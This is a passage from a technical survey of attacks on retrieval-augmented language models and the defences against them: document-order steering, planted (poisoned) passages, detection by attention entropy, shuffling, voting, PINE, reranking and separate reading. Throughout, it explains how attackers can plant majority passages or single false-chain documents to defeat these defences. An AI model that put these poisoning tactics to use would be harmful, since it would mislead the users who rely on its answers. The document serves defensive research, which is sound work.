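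Ren and colleagues' own detector, D-SCAN, measures how a model divides its attention among the documents while it answers. Let *w*<sub>*k*</sub> be document *k*'s share of the attention after adjusting for length. The entropy is

*H* = −Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> log *w*<sub>*k*</sub>.

If five documents each get 20%, *H* is 1.61. If one gets 80% and the others 5% each, it falls to 0.78. Planted documents tended to attract attention and so lower the entropy. With ten runs per question, a simple classifier trained on this and related measures reached an AUC of 0.93 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MuSiQue. With a single run, the AUCs were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88.

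Those tests used planted documents from one attack, PoisonedRAG, so the results may not carry over to other attacks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, concentrated attention was more typical of right answers, so it isn't always a bad sign. An attacker who only reordered genuine documents might therefore go undetected by these measures, especially if the steered answer drew on several documents, such as X and Y.

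## Shuffling, voting and order-invariant reading as remedies

A system can weaken steering without detecting it. It can discard the order in which the documents arrived, combine answers from several orders, or use a model that gives the same answer in every order. It can also rerank the documents or read each one separately. Other options are to repeat the context, reword the prompt, or train the model to answer more consistently, as in Stable-RAG and Chen and colleagues' *PEARL*.

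### A single random shuffle

Suppose a compromised reranker puts the lamp documents in an order that makes the model answer "Austria". If the code that builds the prompt then shuffles them, the model gives that answer with probability *f*, the share of all orders that produce it, instead of 1.

In the earlier example, where 5% of orders worked for three questions in ten, shuffling the documents would cut the attacker's success from about 19% of questions (with 20 tries) to 1.5%. The remaining 1.5% reflects accidental order sensitivity, because the model would give the targeted answer just as often without an attacker.

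The shuffle has to come after the attacker's last chance to change the order, so it is useless if the attacker controls the code that builds the prompt. It also can't bring back a document that the attacker has pushed out of the list.

Shuffling the documents needs no extra runs of the model, but it discards helpful orders as well as harmful ones. The loss seems small with five documents per question. In Yi and colleagues' tests, a random order scored almost as well as most-relevant-first and about 1 to 2 points worse than most-relevant-last. The loss could be larger with long lists, where position matters more, or in a system that has worked out the reasoning chain.

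*EAGR* (2026) describes a system of that kind, which follows links between passages and then sorts the passages it finds into three groups. Passages that mention the entities or values in its reasoning chain come first, then other relevant passages that contributed facts, then everything else. This would move document C of the lamp example towards the front even though C shares few words with the question, but shuffling afterwards would discard this order.

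Another drawback is that two users who ask the same question may get different answers. Sorting the documents by a fixed rule, such as alphabetically by title, avoids this. Every delivered order then leads to the same prompt, so an attacker who can only reorder the documents has no influence. But the model is still as sensitive to order as before, and the fixed order may happen to be a bad one for that question. An attacker who writes documents could also choose titles that sort into a favorable position. Sorting by a code computed from each text and a secret key would make that much harder.

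These arguments are based on how the system works. Nobody seems to have tested a single shuffle as a defence for multi-hop questions, and the main categories of defence in the survey by Tran and colleagues don't include shuffling.

### Voting over several orders

A system can also run the model on several shuffles and combine the results. *Found in the Middle* (2023) introduced this as permutation self-consistency, for tasks in which a model ranks a list. The method shuffles the list in the prompt, collects a ranking from each shuffle, and merges the rankings into one. The rationale is that each order introduces different errors, which partly cancel when the rankings are merged. For question answering, a majority vote is the natural way to combine the results.

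If there are only two possible answers, the effect of a vote is easy to calculate. With an odd number *n* of independent shuffles, the steered answer wins if it gets more than half the votes, which happens with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *f*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, summed over *i* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* shuffles give the steered answer. With *f* = 0.3 and five shuffles, the chance of exactly three votes for "Austria" is 10 × 0.3<sup>3</sup> × 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 13.2%. Four votes add 2.8% and five add 0.2%, so the chance of at least three votes is about 16%.

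| Share of orders giving the steered answer | One shuffle | Vote of five | Vote of fifteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

Voting reinforces the answer that most document orders produce. Adding votes makes "Austria" less likely to be the final answer if fewer than half the orders produce it, and more likely if more than half do. Voting therefore works well against an attack that only reorders the documents and depends on a rare order, but it helps an attacker whose planted text works in most orders.

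For the same reason, voting may raise average accuracy only slightly. If *f* is 0.3 for half the questions and 0.6 for the other half, a single shuffle gives the wrong answer 45% of the time, and a vote over five or fifteen shuffles does so about 42% of the time. In the FACET-PROBE audit, a vote over three runs raised accuracy by only about two points.

With more than two answers, the one with the most votes wins, even if it has no majority. If 40% of orders give "Austria", 30% "Malta" and 30% "Italy", "Austria" will win a vote over many orders. Free-text answers also need to be grouped before counting, so that "Malta" and "Malta, Europe" count as the same answer.

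### Tests of voting on answer options

Zong and colleagues tested voting as a defense against their attack on multiple-choice questions. They took the most frequent answer over all 24 orders of the four options. The table gives MMLU accuracy, in percent, for five of the nine models.

| Model | Original order | Attacker's order | Vote over all orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.7 | 33.2 | 65.4 |
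| InternLM-20B | 59.1 | 29.5 | 60.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.7 | 26.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40.9 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 31.7 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that voting reduces the attack's effect but doesn't fully restore accuracy, since seven of the nine models stayed below their original scores. The remaining errors come from the models' own preferences rather than the attacker, because a vote over all orders gives the same result whichever order the attacker picks. Voting helped models that were right in most orders and hurt weaker ones, as the calculation predicts.

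Falcon's score with voting is far below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 70.9% when the right answer was always the first option and 3.8% when it was always the second, so it evidently tends to pick the first option. Each option comes first in six of the 24 orders, so this tendency spreads the votes almost evenly across the options. Falcon's voting score may therefore depend mostly on how the vote breaks ties.

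They also tried taking the single most confident answer across all orders, which beat the majority vote for six of the nine models. This could be risky if some documents are planted, because Ren and colleagues found that a model assigned higher probabilities to its answers when the context was poisoned.

Corrections that need less computation helped little. Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias toward each option from a prompt with empty options, then adjusts for it. It raised Llama-2-70B's accuracy under attack only from 33.2% to 35.8%. A fixed adjustment can't help much when the bias changes with the arrangement of the options.

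Voting over every order takes too many runs to be practical for longer lists. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that averaging a model's probabilities over all orders removes order sensitivity by definition, but takes *K*! runs for *K* items. Rotating the list takes only *K* runs. For example, A, B, C, X, Y becomes B, C, X, Y, A, and after five runs each document has been in every position once. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found that rotating the answer options improved the accuracy of models that process audio, and that using every order improved it further.

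Rotation is a weaker defence for chains of documents because it largely preserves relative order. If an attacker delivers C, B, A, the rotations are C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. None is the chain order A, B, C. The attacker still influences the vote by choosing the starting order, so the system should shuffle once before it rotates.

### How PINE reads documents without an order

The result of a vote over a sample of orders still depends on which orders are in the sample. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that changes how a model processes documents so that every order gives the same output. PINE works on existing models without further training.

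PINE's developers trace order sensitivity to a language model's causal mask and its position encoding, which marks where each token is and so affects how much attention the token gets. Huang and colleagues removed only the mask, which left the position encoding in place. PINE changes both, in four steps.

1. Let every document attend to every other document. Within a document, the causal mask stays, since the model would otherwise lose track of word order.
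2. Measure how important each document is to each other document. For documents *i* and *j*, add up the attention that the tokens of *i* give to the tokens of *j*, computed without position encoding, and divide by the length of *j*. The division keeps long documents from winning by length alone.
3. Assign new positions for each reader. When the model encodes a document, that document counts as the last one, and the others line up before it with the most important closest. For the question and answer tokens that follow the documents, the most important document likewise gets the closest position.
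4. Repeat this in every layer and every attention head.

For example, suppose document C's importance scores are 0.40 for B, 0.20 for A, 0.10 for Y and 0.05 for X. When the model encodes C, it treats the order as X, Y, A, B, C, but it may use a different order when it encodes A. Only the position numbers used in the attention calculation change, while the text stays in place.

The proof of invariance goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, each token's encoding depends only on the token, so the importance scores, the new positions and the layer's output don't depend on the delivered order. The same then holds for each later layer, because its input encodings don't depend on the delivered order either. The proof requires both changes and a tie-breaking rule for scores that ignores the delivered order.

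Order invariance is appealing for a chain because "Sorel was born in Malta" can draw on A and B wherever they appear. However, the answer can still be wrong. Invariance makes *f* either 0 or 1, so a model that follows the path to Keller will follow it in every order.

### Accuracy and cost of PINE

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on four tasks, none of which was multi-hop question answering. In the task closest in format, Llama-3-70B answered questions using 10 or 20 retrieved documents, exactly one of which contained the answer. PINE scored 1.2 points higher with 10 documents, and 2.0 points lower with 20, than the ordinary model's average over the positions of the answer document. Wang and colleagues suggest that the importance scores become less accurate when there are many documents. The benefit of PINE was therefore that it protected against the worst positions, rather than that it raised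 average accuracy.

Arithmetic problems with reordered conditions are closer to multi-hop reasoning, because the solver has to combine several facts. PINE improved accuracy on these by 12.6% for a Qwen1.5 model with 7 billion parameters and by 5.3% for one with 110 billion. But the problems came from the premise-order study, which had searched for orders that made a model fail, so there was more room for improvement than usual.

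The largest set of results comes from a task in which a model chooses the better of two responses. The table gives percent accuracy on the reasoning questions. The midpoint is the average of the accuracies for the two fixed orders.

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Midpoint | Shuffled | PINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
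| Llama-3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

Wang and colleagues measure PINE's gain against the shuffled score and report 8 to 10 points in most cases. A random mix of two orders should score close to the midpoint of their scores, but for four of these five models the shuffled score is lower than the score for either fixed order. Some other difference between the runs may have lowered it. Against the midpoint, PINE's average gain over all nine models tested falls from 7.1 points to about 3.6, and for Llama-3 8B it almost disappears.

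They also compared PINE with averaging over both orders, on two smaller models. PINE scored 0.2 to 4.8 points higher.

With 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as ordinary processing, and with two responses about twice as long. Memory use hardly changed. Wang and colleagues hadn't optimised their code, so an optimised version might be faster. As it stands, PINE takes more processing time than a vote of five for 20 documents. It also requires access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial services can't apply it.

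PINE puts the documents that attract the most attention closest to the answer, and Ren and colleagues found that documents planted by an attacker tend to attract attention. PINE's sorting step might therefore give the attacker's text the best place in the prompt. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

*Set-LLM* (2025) introduces another order-invariant design for decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT and Llama. The design replaces the usual position encoding and causal mask with versions made for sets, and the paper proves that the output is identical for every order. It presents invariance mainly as a way to make models more reliable when they judge other models' outputs. Like PINE's proof, this one rules out order-only attacks but doesn't show that the model links documents correctly.

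### Ranking the documents again

Shuffling and PINE both ignore the retriever's ranking, whereas a reranker is meant to improve it. A trusted reranker that runs after an order-only attack would replace the attacker's order with its own, much as a fixed sorting rule would. As a defence, though, reranking is mainly used to keep suspicious documents out of the prompt, which Tran and colleagues describe as pushing them below the cut-off.

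*SilentRetrieval* tested this on Natural Questions, with one planted document per question and Llama-2-7B answering from the top five results. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The last column is the attack success rate divided by the share of questions with the planted document in the top five.

| Retrieval | Planted document in top five | Attack success | Success per planted document in top five |
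| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding search | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Embedding search, reranked | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
| Embedding and keyword search | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Embedding and keyword search, reranked | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |

Once the planted document was in the top five, it succeeded about three times in four, with or without reranking (last column). This suggests that the reranker helped by keeping planted documents out of the top five rather than by putting the remaining documents in a safer order.

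Reranking added about 120 milliseconds per question. An attacker who optimised the text against the same reranker recovered some of the loss. This raised the success rate from 46.8% to 51.2% but increased the time to write each document from 15 minutes to 42.

For multi-hop questions, reranking by similarity to the question also has a drawback, because it can push C below the cut-off along with a planted document. Ordering by the evidence chain, as *EAGR* does, would keep C, but if the system had already followed the path to Keller, this ordering would presumably put X and Y first.

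### Reading each document separately

If the model reads documents separately, their order can't affect what it writes about each one. RobustRAG works this way, though it was designed to defend against planted text rather than order effects. It gets an answer from each retrieved passage on its own and then combines the answers, so a few planted passages can influence only a few of them.

*SilentRetrieval* tested a version of this remedy that uses a majority vote. Attack success fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten, at five and ten times the usual processing time. Adding reranking and keyword search to the vote lowered attack success to 25.6% with five passages. These figures count successful attacks, so they don't measure how many correct answers are lost by using the defences.

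In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a conference paper available since October 2026, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) planted up to three passages per question, worded differently but supporting the same wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B read the top five passages for 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%, which gave the attacker a majority of the passages read.

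They tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, a defence that looks for the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. The two defences choose the same answer when answers are short, so their results were identical. Among questions with at least one planted passage in the prompt, attack success fell only from 57.6% to 51.2%. Accuracy without an attack fell further, from 32.8% to 21.6%.

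The number of planted passages explains much of this.

| Planted passages among the five | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, separate reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

The two columns come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. In the undefended test, Li and colleagues changed only the number of planted passages, keeping the questions and genuine passages the same. The defended figures group questions by how many planted passages the retriever happened to return. Even so, separate reading clearly helped against one planted passage but not against three. Two could be enough to win because the genuine passages often disagree or contain no answer. Separate reading shares this weakness with voting over orders, except that the attacker needs a majority of documents rather than of orders.

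When the planted passages had to compete with the full collection, all three reached the top five in only 19.9% of cases. Separate reading worked better in this setting, reducing attack success from 51.3% without a defense to 41.7%.

### Why separate reading breaks a chain

Voting over separate readings requires a passage that can answer the question by itself, which multi-hop questions usually lack. The table shows what a careful model could infer about the founder's birthplace from each lamp document alone.

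| Document read alone | What it contributes | Answer a careful model would give | Likely guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Brandt makes the lamp | don't know | none |
| B | Sorel founded Brandt | don't know | none |
| C | Sorel was born in Malta | don't know | Malta |
| X | Keller made the lamp until 1970 | don't know | none |
| Y | Keller's founder was born in Austria | don't know | Austria |

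The documents together contain the full chain, but the model never reads two links at once. If it abstains when unsure, every vote is "don't know". If it guesses, "Malta" and "Austria" tie at one vote each, even with no attacker.

An attacker could exploit this with one document that states a whole false chain, as AuthChain's does. It would be the only one of the six that appears to answer the question, so its answer would win against five abstentions, or break the tie if the model guesses instead of abstaining. On ordinary questions, separate reading works best against a single planted document, but on multi-hop questions it could let that document win easily. This is an inference, since neither *SilentRetrieval* nor Li and colleagues tested such a document.

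In the available multi-hop result, RobustRAG did not lower the attack success rate. Li and colleagues found a rate of 75.1% on HotpotQA with RobustRAG and 73.5% with no defence. This was a single run with up to three planted passages, so it can't separate the effect of breaking the chain of reasoning across documents from the effect of the number of planted passages. Both rates also include answers that mention the right and wrong answers together, which made up about 22% of those counted in a repeat of the test.

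Their own filter, CoordGuard, did better by leaving the remaining documents together. It looks for a group of passages that resemble both the question and one another, and removes the whole group before the model reads the documents. On HotpotQA, this cut attack success to 30.9% and lowered accuracy without an attack by 1.6 points. On Natural Questions, the drop in accuracy was 13.6 points, because genuine passages on the same subject also resemble one another. CoordGuard can't respond to a change in document order, and it can't detect a single planted passage because it looks only for groups.

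Masking the documents from one another inside a single prompt causes similar problems. Wang and colleagues tested two earlier methods that do this, and both did much worse than PINE on questions with 10 or 20 documents, even though only one document mattered for each question.

A system could try to keep the protection of voting while still connecting facts across documents by splitting the question into steps. It would ask each document who makes the lamp, take a vote, then ask who founded that firm and vote again. But an error at any hop carries into the later ones, so an attacker needs to win only one vote. *Transforming Questions and Documents for Semantically Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared answering sub-questions in sequence with answering the original question from all the retrieved text at once. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini did better with all the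 text at once, with the largest gains on datasets such as MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. The comparison involved no attacker, but it suggests that splitting the reading can worsen results even when every document is genuine.

### Evidence for each remedy

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect, "argued" means the effect follows from how the remedy works, and "unknown" means there is neither a test nor a firm argument.

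| Remedy | Accidental order effects | Order-only attacks | Planted documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single random shuffle | Tested on multi-hop questions: accuracy close to relevance order with five documents | Argued: success falls from certain to *f* | Argued: no help if the text works in any order |
| Vote over shuffles | Tested: small gain in accuracy | Tested on answer options; argued for documents | Argued: backfires if most orders give the attacker's answer |
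| Order-invariant reading (PINE) | Tested where one document holds the answer; unknown for multi-hop questions | Argued: the proof leaves order no influence | Unknown: sorting by attention might favour planted text |
| Reranking by relevance | Tested on multi-hop questions: almost no gain over a random order | Argued: a trusted reranker replaces the attacker's order | Tested on ordinary questions: success fell from 57.5% to 46.8% |
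| Separate reading with a vote | Argued: removes order effects but breaks the chain | Argued: same as for accidental effects | Tested: helps against one planted passage on ordinary questions; no help on HotpotQA |
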